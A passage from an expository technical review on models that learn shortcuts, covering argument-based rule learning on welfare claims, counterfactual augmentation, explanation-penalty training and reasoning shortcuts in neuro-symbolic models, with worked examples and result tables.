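3. The expert explains that case.
4. The program learns a new set of rules, and the process starts again until no such case is left.

Možina and colleagues used 2,400 type A claims, 70% for training and 30% for testing. Without explanations, the program learned six rules for refusing a claim and was right 99% of the time. Five rules were correct or nearly so, but the sixth refused everyone over 89, and none involved distance. After the expert explained seven cases, the program had eleven rules. These no longer included the false rule, and they contained both halves of the distance condition, with a threshold of 735 instead of 750 (this version of the data measured distance on a longer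 scale). The program got one of the 720 test claims wrong.

The final rules still had faults that this test barely detected. They refused everyone under 60 but ignored sex, so a man of 62 could get the benefit. Možina and colleagues explain that every man between 60 and 65 who was refused in the training data had also failed another condition, so the program could classify them all correctly without using their sex.

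The published rules did worse on the contributions condition. A claimant with two or more unpaid years should be refused, which covers 26 possible patterns of unpaid years. The rules let through ten of these, including eight of the ten patterns with exactly two unpaid years. This count comes from checking the rules against each pattern and does not appear in the paper. The program prompts the expert only about claims it gets wrong, and type A data contain few claims that would reveal these gaps.

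Možina and colleagues also tested the programs after replacing some of the training labels with random answers. With 20% of labels replaced, ABCN2 was right on 92.0% of the test claims and CN2 on 88.7%. With 40% replaced, they were right on 85.0% and 83.3%. Tolerating wrong labels matters because, according to research they cite, 20% may be a low estimate of the share of benefit decisions that are wrong. However, the explained cases came from error-free data and kept their correct labels. In an agency's real records, the case that the program most often gets wrong might be one that the agency decided wrongly, and the expert would have to notice the error.

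Experts can also give bad reasons, but in a doctoral dissertation on the method, Možina found that false arguments did not make the learned model worse. ABCN2 did better than CN2 in all the experiments, but there were too few for a valid statistical test. Experts also can't supply all their relevant knowledge in advance and need to see some of the program's results first, which Možina (2018) gives in *Arguments in Interactive Machine Learning* as a practical reason for working case by case.

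ABCN2 produces readable rules, so an expert can check them directly for such faults. Možina and colleagues expect that other learning methods could use arguments in similar ways, but their experiment does not show that a few explained cases would correct a neural network.

### Editing texts

Counterfactual data augmentation adds edited copies of texts to the training data so that a shortcut no longer predicts the label. Often the edit is small and changes the correct label, as in the contrast sets that researchers use for testing. Texts are harder to alter than welfare claims, where a program can change the age and work out the new label.

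If developers know the shortcut, they can edit training examples to change it while keeping the label. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023) gives the example of a model that diagnoses patients from medical notes. In the training data, the diagnosis may be correlated with which caregiver wrote the note, and this correlation may change elsewhere. Adding versions of each note as other caregivers might have written it, with the same diagnosis, would weaken the correlation.

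Experiments with human-edited texts have had mixed results. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, studied why, using a simple theoretical example and two datasets edited by crowdworkers. The features that people edited were valid reasons for the label, but training on the edits could prevent a model from learning other valid features that nobody had edited, and could strengthen shortcuts already in the data. Joshi and He conclude that the edits need to be more varied. Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022), in *CORE*, added variety by finding related passages in existing text and having a language model use them to guide its edits. In sentiment analysis and natural language inference, this helped models on new kinds of data more than other augmentation methods did.

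Plyler and Chi (2025), in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, removed the human editor altogether. Their classifier has two parts: a selector picks one sentence from a review, and a second part decides from that sentence alone. The aim might be to predict how a reviewer rated a beer's smell. Beers that smell good usually taste good too, so the selector may pick a sentence about taste. Their method tries to break this connection by repeating four steps:

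1. Train a selector.
2. In each review, replace the selected sentence with one selected from a review with the opposite label, and reverse the label.
3. Add the altered reviews to the originals.
4. Train a new selector on the combined data.

Suppose a positive review reads, "This beer smells great. It tastes fantastic." If the selector correctly picks the first sentence, the altered review might read, "This beer smells terrible. It tastes fantastic," with a negative label. Praise for the taste now appears with both labels and no longer predicts the label. *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time* (2022) described an earlier method that did this once. Its conclusion suggested repeating the process, because a better selector should lead to better edits.

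Plyler and Chi measured precision, the share of selected sentences that human annotators had also marked as relevant. These annotations played no part in training. The figures are averages over three runs, with standard deviations for the repeated version:

| What the model had to judge | No augmentation | One round | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 47.5% | 62.9% | 66.6% ± 17.5 |
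| Beer: smell | 56.0% | 77.8% | 93.6% ± 2.8 |
| Beer: palatability | 23.1% | 24.7% | 37.6% ± 21.0 |
| Hotel: location | 71.0% | 84.7% | 88.0% ± 0.8 |
| Hotel: service | 66.8% | 70.0% | 74.0% ± 4.5 |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 55.8% | 53.9% | 56.0% ± 17.1 |

The method took at most five rounds. It worked very well for smell and location but hardly at all for cleanliness, and its results for appearance and palatability varied widely between runs. On two further sets of reviews written by a language model, repeated rounds raised precision from 50.3% to 63.2% for headphone connectivity and from 54.6% to 57.4% for restaurants.

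This method assumes that the valid reason predicts the label better than any shortcut does, and it uses no domain knowledge to identify the right sentences. Plyler and Chi prove, for a simplified case with two yes-or-no signals, that the selector's errors shrink with each round only if they start below a certain level. Above that level, each round removes more of the valid signal, and the selector ends up choosing the shortcut. If descriptions of taste predicted the smell rating better than descriptions of smell did, the method could make the model's reasons worse.

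### How far to trust the improvement

Some improvement on the dedicated tests is expected, because they come from the same rules as the tailored training sets. In the Article 6 study, every case with a failed issue failed exactly one, in both the tailored training data and the dedicated tests. Success was still not guaranteed, since the test cases were new, and the welfare networks had reached only about 86% after training on 2,400 type B claims. The ordinary test is more independent evidence, because its cases are more like the original training data than the tailored data. The Article 6 networks trained on tailored data still did slightly better on it.

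None of these tests can reveal a mistake in the rules. Collenette and colleagues' published hierarchy asks whether the applicant tried to escape trial and whether they waived the right to defend themselves. The formula that combines the two answers is

(waived ∧ ¬escaped) ∨ ¬escaped

This is true whenever the applicant did not try to escape, so the answer about the waiver never matters. If that was not what the experts intended, a network trained on cases from this formula would learn the mistake, and every test built from the same formula would count it as correct.

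Only decisions from outside the hierarchy could reveal such a mistake. Collenette and colleagues tested their rules on 30 real cases, in addition to the ten from their earlier work, and the program reached the same verdict as the European Court of Human Rights in 29 of the 30. They attribute the one error to a wrong description of the facts. Steging and colleagues tested their networks only on generated cases, because using real ones would have required legal experts to read the judgments and record the factors by hand.

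An agency that wanted to tailor its own data would have trouble finding enough suitable cases. If its files resembled type A data, it would have to search about 345,000 claims to find 200 that fail only the age condition, given the published feature ranges. If Bench-Capon was right that people rarely apply without some hope of success, the files would contain more near misses and need less tailoring.

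The agency could instead take rightly granted claims, change the age to 30, label them as refused, and add them to the original files, as in counterfactual augmentation. Edited claims of this kind can also serve as tests. The combined set would keep the ordinary cases that a type B set leaves out. But Joshi and He's results suggest that a network trained on many edits to age might learn the age condition and neglect others that the agency had not thought to edit.

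## Does training a model on the right explanations change how it decides?

Tailored training sets and edited texts correct a model by changing its cases. Explanation-guided learning changes what the training rewards. For each training case, or for some of them, a person supplies an annotated rationale, which marks the words or image regions that justify the label (or those that don't). The algorithm then adjusts the model to lower the sum of two quantities:

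Total loss = prediction error + λ × explanation penalty

The explanation penalty grows as the model's own explanation, usually a feature attribution, departs from the annotated rationale. The number λ sets the penalty's weight, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. Correcting the model's explanations is meant to make it decide for the right reasons, but attributions can mislead people about a model's reasons, so they may be a poor training target.

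### A penalty on the wrong pixels

The approach goes back to Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Their explanation is the input gradient, which measures how fast the model's output changes when one input feature changes slightly. For each case, the penalty is

Σ_d ( A_d · ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p_k )²

Here A_d is 1 if the annotator marked feature x_d as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and p_k is the model's predicted probability for class k.

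A small example, not from the paper, shows the effect. A model has to tell boots from bags, and in the training images every boot has a red patch in the corner and every bag has a blue one. Let g be 1 for the shape of a boot and −1 for the shape of a bag, and let s be 1 for a red patch and −1 for a blue one. The model computes a score z, and its probability for "boot" is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The annotator marks s as irrelevant.

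| Model | Prediction error, boot with red patch | Penalty | Answer for a boot with a blue patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = g + 2s | 0.049 | 3.28 | Bag |
| z = 3g | 0.049 | 0 | Boot |

Both models have z = 3 and a probability of 0.953 for the training image, so their prediction error is the same. For the first model, the gradient for s is (1 − 2 × 0.953) × 2 = −1.81, and its square is 3.28. With λ = 0.01, the total loss is 0.081 for the first model and 0.049 for the second, so training favours the second.

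Ross and colleagues ran a larger version with handwritten digits. Each training image had a grey square in one corner whose shade revealed the digit. In the test images, the shade was random. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training but 55% on the test. The same kind of network scored 96% on the test when the digits had no squares. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to the level without squares.

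They could not choose λ by the usual method of trying several values and keeping the one that scores best on held-out data. If the held-out data contain the same shortcut, a model scores better by using it. They instead recommend a value that makes the two parts of the loss roughly equal.

Marking features as irrelevant cannot teach a model a condition it has missed. If an official marked all 52 noise features in the welfare domain, a network that also ignored age and distance would incur no penalty. Requiring large gradients for the relevant features would not work either, because even a perfect network has a zero gradient for age when the person is 84, far from the threshold. This is partly why Ross and colleagues penalise only irrelevant features.

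### Correcting explanations one at a time

In explanatory interactive learning, a person supplies the annotations in response to the model's explanations. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) set out the procedure, and Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, developed it further:

1. The program picks a case and presents its answer with an explanation.
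2. The person corrects the answer if it is wrong. If the answer is right but the explanation points to something irrelevant, the person marks that part.
3. The program turns the mark into training material and retrains the model.
4. The process repeats until the model is good enough or the budget runs out.

For step 3, Schramowski and colleagues compared the gradient penalty with adding copies of the case that have the same label but random values in the marked part. They used small images of clothing with decoy pixels that revealed the class during training. A program simulated the person giving corrections and made no mistakes. Without corrections, a network scored 97% in training and 48% on the test. Adding one altered copy per image raised the test score to 82%, and either three copies or the penalty raised it to 85%.

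They also worked on a real problem, telling healthy sugar beet leaves from diseased ones. A network using hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light, was right 99% of the time, but its explanations pointed to the agar under the leaves. After training with a penalty on the background, accuracy was 95%. The researchers then replaced the background in the test images with a uniform average. When that average came from whole training images, the original network scored 50% and the corrected one 82%. When it came from the background alone, they scored 81% and 87%. The correction helped in both tests, but how much depended heavily on the replacement.

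### Three shortcuts and four uses of an annotation

In these experiments, the shortcut occupied a region that someone could outline. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, compared several kinds of shortcut and several ways of using the same annotation. They pasted items of clothing onto photographs at random sizes, angles and positions, and trained networks to recognise ten types of clothing. Because they built the images, they knew exactly which pixels belonged to the clothing.

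The shortcut was a coloured square in the upper left corner, the subject of the background photograph, or a tint over the whole image. It matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. The models were ResNet18, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and a vision transformer already trained on a large collection of photographs. In the main test, the shortcut was assigned at random, so it matched the class only 10% of the time. The more often the shortcut had matched the class in training, the lower the unguided networks scored on this test.

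They added one of four objectives to the ordinary loss:

| Objective | What it adds to training | Accuracy with random cues | Agreement of explanations with the outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Practice on images with only the clothing, on a plain background | Clearest gains, for squares and strong background cues | Modest gains |
| Uncertainty | Practice on images with the clothing covered, where the right output is equal odds for every class | Rarely improved | No consistent gain |
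| Invariance | A penalty on attribution outside the clothing | Small, inconsistent gains | Large gains |
| Alignment | A reward for an attribution map that resembles the outline | Small, inconsistent gains | Large gains |

Invariance and Alignment raised the share of attribution that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy with random cues by at most 1.6 points. Training on clothing alone raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. For each objective, Dembinsky and colleagues reported the λ that scored best on the random-cue test itself. A developer without such a test could not choose λ this way, and would probably see smaller accuracy gains from all four objectives.

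They checked more directly what the networks relied on by giving them images with only the clothing or only the cue. Sufficiency produced the clearest shift towards the clothing. Part of that shift is unsurprising, because Sufficiency adds images to training that look just like the clothing-only test images. The better scores on complete images with random cues are more independent evidence that the networks had changed.

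The explanations did not necessarily become more faithful when the networks improved. To measure faithfulness, Dembinsky and colleagues altered the pixels that an explanation ranked highest, then those it ranked lowest, and compared how soon the network changed its answer. With background cues that matched 95% of the time, Sufficiency made ResNet18 more accurate and more reliant on the clothing, but faithfulness fell for all six explanation methods they tried.

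### How a model can meet the penalty and keep its shortcut

A third model of the boots and bags shows one way this can happen. It has z = g + 2h(s), where h(s) is 1 whenever s is above 0.5 and −1 whenever s is below −0.5, and rises steeply in between. In the training images s is always exactly 1 or −1, and h is flat at both points. The gradient with respect to s is therefore zero, and so is the penalty. The total loss is 0.049, the same as for the sound model, but this model still calls a boot with a blue patch a bag.

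Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, found the same problem in a trained network. They gave it two features and penalised its gradient with respect to the second. At the training points, the boundary between the classes was almost vertical, as it should be if the second feature has no influence. Between the points it curved, so the second feature still mattered. Forcing the whole model to be smoother could straighten the boundary, but it also makes it harder for a model to learn from valid features.

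Their alternative is to change the irrelevant features during training and require the right answer anyway. If the program changes s from 1 to −1 for the boot, the third model's prediction error rises from 0.049 to 1.31. The method works less well when there are many irrelevant features, such as the thousands of pixels an image background can have. In a regression example with one valid feature and D shortcut features, they prove that training with random changes leaves the shortcuts with D/(D + K) of the total weight, where K increases with the precision of the valid feature. If K is 10, ten shortcut features get half the weight and ninety get 90%.

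Another weakness of the Invariance objective follows from its formula, which penalises the share of attribution outside the clothing rather than the amount. Suppose the square accounts for 40 units of attribution and the clothing for 60. If the network becomes twice as sensitive to the clothing's pixels, the outside share falls from 40% to 25%, even though the network is still as sensitive to the square as before.

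Masking the background doesn't remove a colour tint, because the tint also covers the clothing. If a program cuts out a boot with a reddish tint and puts it on a plain background, the boot is still reddish, and a network can go on using the tint to classify it. An attribution map doesn't help much either, because a network that reads the tint from the boot's pixels would have all its attribution inside the outline, just like a network that recognises the shape. In Dembinsky and colleagues' experiment, Sufficiency lost most of its advantage with tints, and the two attribution objectives came closer to it, though their gains were still small. Counterfactual augmentation with random tints could help, but only if the developer knew that the tint was the problem.

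### Why other studies found larger gains

Ross and colleagues' digits were a favourable case for the penalty because the squares matched the digit in every training image. The ordinary network lost about 41 points of accuracy as a result, which left a lot to recover. Dembinsky and colleagues' shortcuts were weaker, and their gains were largest where the shortcut was strongest. Ross and colleagues also marked only the square, while the attribution objectives in the later study covered everything outside the clothing. The later penalties were sometimes a hundred times smaller than the prediction error, whereas Ross and colleagues recommend keeping the two roughly balanced. Dembinsky and colleagues reply that even small values of λ changed the explanations and larger ones added little. This shows that the penalties were large enough to change the explanations, but it is less clear that they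 were large enough to change the decisions.

Stronger penalties can do better. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, penalise the largest gradient anywhere within a set distance of the training image, changing only the irrelevant pixels. If that distance is large enough, the steep part of h in the third model no longer escapes. Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so one version of their method calculates an upper limit for it. They measured accuracy in the group of images on which each model did worst:

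| Images | No guidance | Ross and colleagues' penalty | Heo and colleagues' combined method | Upper-limit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with grey squares | 22.4% | 85.4% | 88.1% | 94.7% |
| Skin images with added patches | 48.4% | 68.3% | 70.1% | 78.1% |
| Photographs of skin lesions | 51.7% | 63.0% | 70.9% | 71.5% |
| Plant leaves | 52.5% | 64.8% | 76.0% | 82.3% |

The original penalty raised the worst-group score on all four, but average accuracy across the groups fell from 82.0% to 72.5% on the lesion photographs. Some scores also varied widely between runs.

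These gains do not all come from the annotations. Most of the methods also use weight decay, a general penalty on large weights that makes a model smoother. When Ghitu and colleagues kept weight decay at its best setting and removed more and more annotations, the methods that used it scored about the same. They suspect that weight decay produced much of the improvement in earlier studies. Weight decay can't explain Ross and colleagues' result with the digits, because their ordinary network had the same weight penalty as the guided one.

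In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) found that the gradient penalty helped little and that a design closer to Sufficiency helped much more. Their network processes the full image and a copy that contains only the annotated region. An extra layer learns to make the features of the full image resemble those of the copy. They trained the network on simple drawings of foxes, which have triangular heads, and cats, which have round ones. They then tested it on drawings without bodies to find out whether it had learned about heads. After 100 training images, it scored 81.3%, compared with 62.3% for ordinary training and 60.6% for the gradient penalty. The advantage disappeared with 1,000 training images of which only a tenth were foxes.

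### Training on highlighted words

For text, annotators highlight the words that justify a label. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained a language model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and penalized it when its attention did not match the highlights. In each layer of the model, attention weights determine how much each word draws on the others. The penalty applied only to the top layer.

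They scored explanations by how reliably highlighted words ranked above the rest, where guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100. The score for top-layer attention rose from 35.6 to 78.6. The scores for four of the five other attribution methods changed by at most 0.3 points, and the fifth rose from 59.0 to 64.5. The change was confined to the layer the penalty covered, so lower layers could still process other words as before.

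The guided models scored 0.2 to 2.1 points higher on reviews from other sources, mostly because fewer training runs turned out badly. These gains came without much change in what the models relied on. To see whether more reliance on the highlighted words would help further, Ferreira and colleagues switched to an attribution method that combines attention from all layers and forced the penalty close to its minimum. By every attribution method, the model now relied more on the highlighted words, but its classification score fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on the original kind of review and by about 1.5 to 2.5 points on the other sources.

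Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tried a similar penalty, on last-layer attention, with four small language models and 14 tasks from six datasets. The average effect was positive in 27 of the 56 combinations. Their published percentages imply that the improvement was consistent across repeated runs in only ten, five of them with BERT. BERT's largest reported gain was in recognising whether a sentence contains an argument. Its score rose by 14% on topics it had not seen in training and by 1% on familiar topics. Since Ferreira and colleagues found that a model can satisfy this kind of penalty in one layer, the higher score doesn't establish that BERT relied more on the highlighted words.

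Kamp and colleagues also tested whether a common measure called sufficiency could predict when highlights would help. Sufficiency is the model's probability for the right label given the full text minus its probability given only the highlighted words, so a value near zero means the highlights are enough. The researchers expected such highlights to be the most useful for training, but found no reliable link between sufficiency and usefulness.

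### What annotations cost, and what happens when they are incomplete

Tao and Shokri put the price of a label at 1.2 cents per image and the price of outlining a region at 3.6 cents, based on the rates of an online labour market. They argue that outlines are worth buying because the network then needs far fewer images. An image with both costs 4.8 cents, four times as much as a label, so the network has to manage with less than a quarter of the images to save money. Their accuracy figures give a mixed picture (the costs are calculated here from their prices):

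| Task | Labels only | Cost | Labels and outlines | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a triangle | 200 images, 82.7% | $2.40 | 50 images, 83.9% | $2.40 |
| Direction of a triangle | 500 images, 86.3% | $6.00 | 100 images, 87.4% | $4.80 |
| Foxes and cats | 1,500 images, 88.1% | $18.00 | 500 images, 87.4% | $24.00 |

Outlines are more attractive when images are scarce, as with a rare disease, and less so when only a doctor or lawyer can draw them.

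Developers may not need to annotate every example. In a simple image task with two equally valid rules, Ross and colleagues switched a network from one rule to the other by annotating about 5% of the examples. Only 50 annotated examples (0.2%) were enough when every training step included some of them. On the digits with grey squares, the upper-limit version of Ghitu and colleagues' method did about as well with a small share of the annotations as with all of them.

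Wrong annotations did more damage than missing ones. Ghitu and colleagues distorted the outlines of the irrelevant regions and found that making them too small had little effect. Making them too large did the most harm, because training then also penalized the model for using valid evidence.

The same kind of mistake is harmful in text, where it means highlighting too little. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) gave a trained model only the highlighted parts of reading comprehension passages, and its accuracy rose from 68% to 74%. The advantage disappeared once they removed about 40% of the highlighted words. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. On two other datasets, the model needed more than 90% of the highlighted words. Kamp and colleagues similarly found that training for hate speech detection mostly worked better with every word that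 any annotator had highlighted than with only the words that all of them had.

Even complete highlights can mislead a model. When Carton and colleagues gave a model only the highlights, it answered wrongly in 26% of cases, and it would have answered about a quarter of those correctly with the full passage. So the researchers tried leaving unhelpful highlights out of training, along with other changes such as giving more weight to omitted words. Accuracy rose by 0.4% to 3%, with the largest gain on the reading comprehension task.

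An annotator can also overlook a shortcut. Ghitu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that relied less on one shortcut came to rely more on another. If someone annotating X-rays marks the hospital tag but misses a telltale border left by the scanner, the penalty could make the model depend more on the border.

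## Does building the rules into the model guarantee the right reasons?

Tailored data and explanation penalties push a network towards rules that someone has already written down. A more direct approach is to build those rules into the model. In a neuro-symbolic model, a neural network first estimates which concepts are present in the input, such as a red light or a pedestrian. Rules that training cannot change then derive the label from those concepts. Such a model can't leave out a condition as Bench-Capon's networks did, but its concepts may not mean what their names suggest.

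### From editable rules to fixed ones

KBANN (knowledge-based artificial neural networks), an early form of the idea, was developed by Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik in the early 1990s. It translates rules into a network before training. For the welfare benefit, each of the six conditions could have a node with a link of weight 4 to the output node, which would switch on only if its total input exceeded 22. Six satisfied conditions give 24 and five give 20, so the untrained network would already apply the rule. Training then adjusts the weights, which can repair incomplete or slightly wrong rules but isn't guaranteed to preserve correct ones. Developers can afterwards read the revised rules out of the network.

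In the models that Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, survey, the rules stay as they are. If the rules give each combination of concepts exactly one label, the probability of label y for input x is

P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x)

The sum runs over every combination of concepts c for which the rules give y. Suppose a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and may otherwise go. For one photograph, the network puts the probability of a red light at 0.9 and that of a pedestrian at 0.2, and treats the two as independent:

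| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | Stop |
| Yes | No | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | Stop |
| No | Yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | Stop |
| No | No | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | Go |

The probability of "stop" is 0.18 + 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.92. If "stop" is the right answer, training adjusts the network to raise that total. The training data usually contain only photographs and correct decisions, because having people mark every concept in every image is expensive. So the data don't indicate which of the three "stop" rows is the true one.

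DeepProbLog, one of the best-known systems, works this way. Logic tensor networks instead use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. Semantic loss penalizes the network during training for breaking the rules, but the network still predicts the label itself, so its decisions can break them. Concept bottleneck models also predict concepts first, but they learn the final step from data, usually as a weighted sum.

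### The right label from the wrong concept

A reasoning shortcut occurs when a neuro-symbolic model makes correct, rule-abiding decisions based on wrongly recognised concepts. Suppose the car's network has learned to report pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians. When someone crosses the road at a green light, the network reports a red light and the car correctly stops. Swapping the two concepts never changes the decision, because the rule is to stop for a pedestrian or a red light. The decision would also stay the same if the network reported both as red lights.

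A dedicated test set would not expose this fault if the tester scored only the decisions. For the pedestrian condition, the set would contain only photographs with a pedestrian and no red light, and the car would stop every time. No photograph exists on which this fault leads to a wrong decision. The welfare networks' faults were easier to find because each faulty rule gave the wrong answer on at least one claim.

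The model's explanation is misleading too. It gives a red light as the reason the car stopped. This is faithful to the second step, since the rule did receive that concept, but wrong about what was on the street. Formal verification has the same weakness. An engineer could prove that the car stops whenever the model predicts a pedestrian, but the proof would not show that the car stops for real pedestrians.

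Marconato and colleagues point out that none of this matters to someone who only wants accurate decisions that comply with the rules, as long as the rules and the kind of data stay the same. It does matter when someone reuses the concepts. In their example, an ambulance may drive through red lights in an emergency, but with the swapped concepts it would drive on when there were pedestrians in the road.

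### Learning digits from two sums

A smaller example, not taken from any of the papers, is simple enough to check completely. A network has to learn to read handwritten 0s, 1s and 2s from pairs of images labelled only with the sum of their digits. It reads each image separately and in the same way, and a fixed rule adds the two readings. The only pairs in the training data are 0 + 1 = 1 and 0 + 2 = 2.

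If r(0) is the network's reading of a handwritten 0, and so on, the training data require

r(0) + r(1) = 1

r(0) + r(2) = 2

No reading can be negative, so r(0) must be 0 or 1. Each choice fixes the other two readings, which leaves exactly two solutions:

| | Reads 0 as | Reads 1 as | Reads 2 as | Answer to 0 + 1 | Answer to 0 + 2 | Answer to 0 + 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended solution | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
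| Shortcut | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The shortcut misreads every digit but still gets every training sum right. Thousands more images of the same two pairs, in any handwriting, would not rule it out, but examples of 0 + 0 would, because the shortcut gives their sum as 2.

Pairs of equal digits are especially useful. If the training data include d + d for some digit d, then 2 × r(d) = 2d, so the network must read d correctly. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth proved a more general version in 2023, summarised by Marconato and colleagues, for networks that read every object in the same way. If each concept, when repeated in every position, gives a different label, then a network whose labels become more accurate is also forced towards the right concepts. Addition meets this condition, but a rule that depends only on whether two bits differ does not. Under that rule, 0 and 0 give the same label as 1 and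 1, so a network can read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 and still get every label right.

### When shortcuts exist, and how many

Shortcuts are possible when different concepts can produce the same labels under the rules and the network is flexible enough to learn the wrong ones. This can happen even if the rules and data contain no mistakes. The stopping rule is complete, yet the swapped concepts would fit perfectly even with unlimited, correctly labeled data covering every combination of lights and pedestrians.

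By contrast, the rule y = 2c₁ + c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are yes-or-no concepts, gives a different label for each of the four combinations. A model trained on all four can therefore get the labels right only by getting the concepts right.

Marconato and colleagues give a formula for counting shortcuts. Let g be the true combination of concepts in an input, α(g) the combination that the network reports for it, and β the rules, which turn a combination into a label. Then

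number of shortcuts = (number of mappings α with β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data) − 1

The last term removes the correct mapping, in which the network outputs exactly what is there, from the count. The formula counts only mappings that the network can learn and that always give the same combination for the same g.

For the car, the network must output "no red light, no pedestrian" correctly, because only that combination leads to "go". For each of the three "stop" combinations, it can output any of the three. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings, of which one is correct and 26 are shortcuts. M combinations that lead to the same label contribute a factor of M^M, so the count grows very fast. If a neuro-symbolic model had to work out the welfare benefit's six conditions from scanned application files, one combination would lead to a grant and 63 to a refusal. By the same formula,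 which the paper does not apply to this benefit, the model would have 63⁶³ − 1 shortcuts, or about 2 × 10¹¹³.

Both counts assume that the network can output any combination for any input. Restricting the network reduces the number of shortcuts. For the rule that tests whether two bits differ, there are 15 shortcuts if the network processes both bits together, but only one, the swap, if it processes each bit separately and in the same way.

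For larger tasks, a tool called countrss estimates the count by treating it as the number of solutions to a logical formula. Developers can run it before training. If the count is zero, a theorem guarantees that a model that predicts labels perfectly on unlimited data has the right concepts, as long as the way it applies the rules doesn't reward hedging between concepts with different labels. DeepProbLog meets this condition.

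The simplest way to find out whether a trained model has taken a shortcut is to label the concepts in some test cases and compare them with the model's. Without such labels, developers can train several models and see whether they disagree about the concepts. Disagreement among models that classify almost perfectly is a sign of shortcuts, but agreement doesn't rule them out, since all the models may have learned the same one.

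### Shortcuts as symmetries

In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) consider all the ways of assigning values to the network's outputs that fit the rules and labels. One of these assignments is the intended one, and the others are shortcuts.

In their first example, the network should read four kinds of image, here called A, B, C and D, as 0, 1, 2 and 3. It must use each digit once, and the clues are A + D = 3 and B + C = 3. Eight solutions fit, including an incorrect one with B as 2 and C as 1.

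A symmetry is a relabelling of the values that turns every solution into another solution. Exchanging 1 and 2 is a symmetry of this puzzle. Takemura and colleagues prove that a task has a shortcut if exchanging two values turns a solution into another solution. This gives a simple test for shortcuts, but a task with no such exchange can still have one. In their counterexample, three kinds of image, A, B and C, should be labelled 0, 1 and 2. The clues require only that B come one step after A, and C one step after B, on a dial where 0 follows 2. Exchanging any two values breaks a clue, but the labels 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 also fit, because turning the whole dial preserves the steps.

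The analysis also shows how many labels a developer needs to identify the intended solution. In the dial example, one is enough because the value of A fixes the other two. The first example takes two, because learning that A is 0 leaves two of the eight solutions, and then learning that B is 1 leaves one. With k shortcuts and r possible values, the developer needs at least log_r(k + 1) labels, rounded up, and at most one for every output on which the solutions disagree.

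Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But on eight benchmark tasks, a search that stopped after 10,000 solutions took about half a second or less. Even when each output had to have a different value, only two of the eight tasks were free of shortcuts, and both driving tasks reached the search limit.

Takemura and colleagues then removed shortcuts by fixing one output at a time to its intended value. Without the requirement of different values, the digit tasks needed one or two such repairs. BDD-OIA, a driving task with real dashcam images, needed all 21 of its outputs fixed, so the analysis saved no work compared with specifying every concept. For the other driving task, they report that the repair still failed after 100 steps. This is puzzling because that task also has only 21 outputs, and fixing all of them should leave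 a single solution.

In an August 2026 reply, *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, Xu questions how far the symmetry analysis extends. Takemura and colleagues define a symmetry as one relabelling that applies to every output. This suits digits, but four of the eight benchmarks have outputs of different kinds. One of these, CLE4EVR, asks whether two objects match in colour, shape and material. Using a single relabelling there requires numbering the values so that each number stands for a colour, a shape and a material. When Xu did this in the most direct way, symmetries failed to connect 90.91% of the pairs of solutions, and which shapes counted as interchangeable depended on their order in a settings file. When each output had its own relabelling, symmetries connected every pair, so the alternatives are all the same fault with the values relabelled. Xu does not claim that the published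 shortcut counts are wrong.

Xu also tested where shortcuts appear in practice by training models on digit arithmetic. In ten runs per task, models misread digits but still gave the right answer in 94 cases. All 94 occurred where a product was zero, so the other digit could be anything. None occurred at twelve other answers where the theory also allowed them. When Xu changed the rule so that it treated 7 as it had treated zero, the errors shifted to products involving 7. Random misreadings at the models' own error rates would have produced about 62 such cases, so not all 94 are evidence that training favoured a shortcut.

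### How well the remedies work

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) compared several remedies in *Right for the Right Reasons: Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts via Prototypical Neurosymbolic AI*, which shares its main title with Ross and colleagues' paper on the gradient penalty. Their main test used pairs of handwritten digits labelled with their sum, with only some combinations of digits in the training data. They measured how well each model recognised the digits with the F1 score, which takes account of both missed and false detections and is 1 for a perfect model:

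| Remedy | Extra knowledge | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Reconstruction | None | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Reward for using all concepts | None | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Concept labels | Every 4 and 9 labelled | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Concept labels and reward | Every 4 and 9 labelled | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| All three of the above | Every 4 and 9 labelled | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
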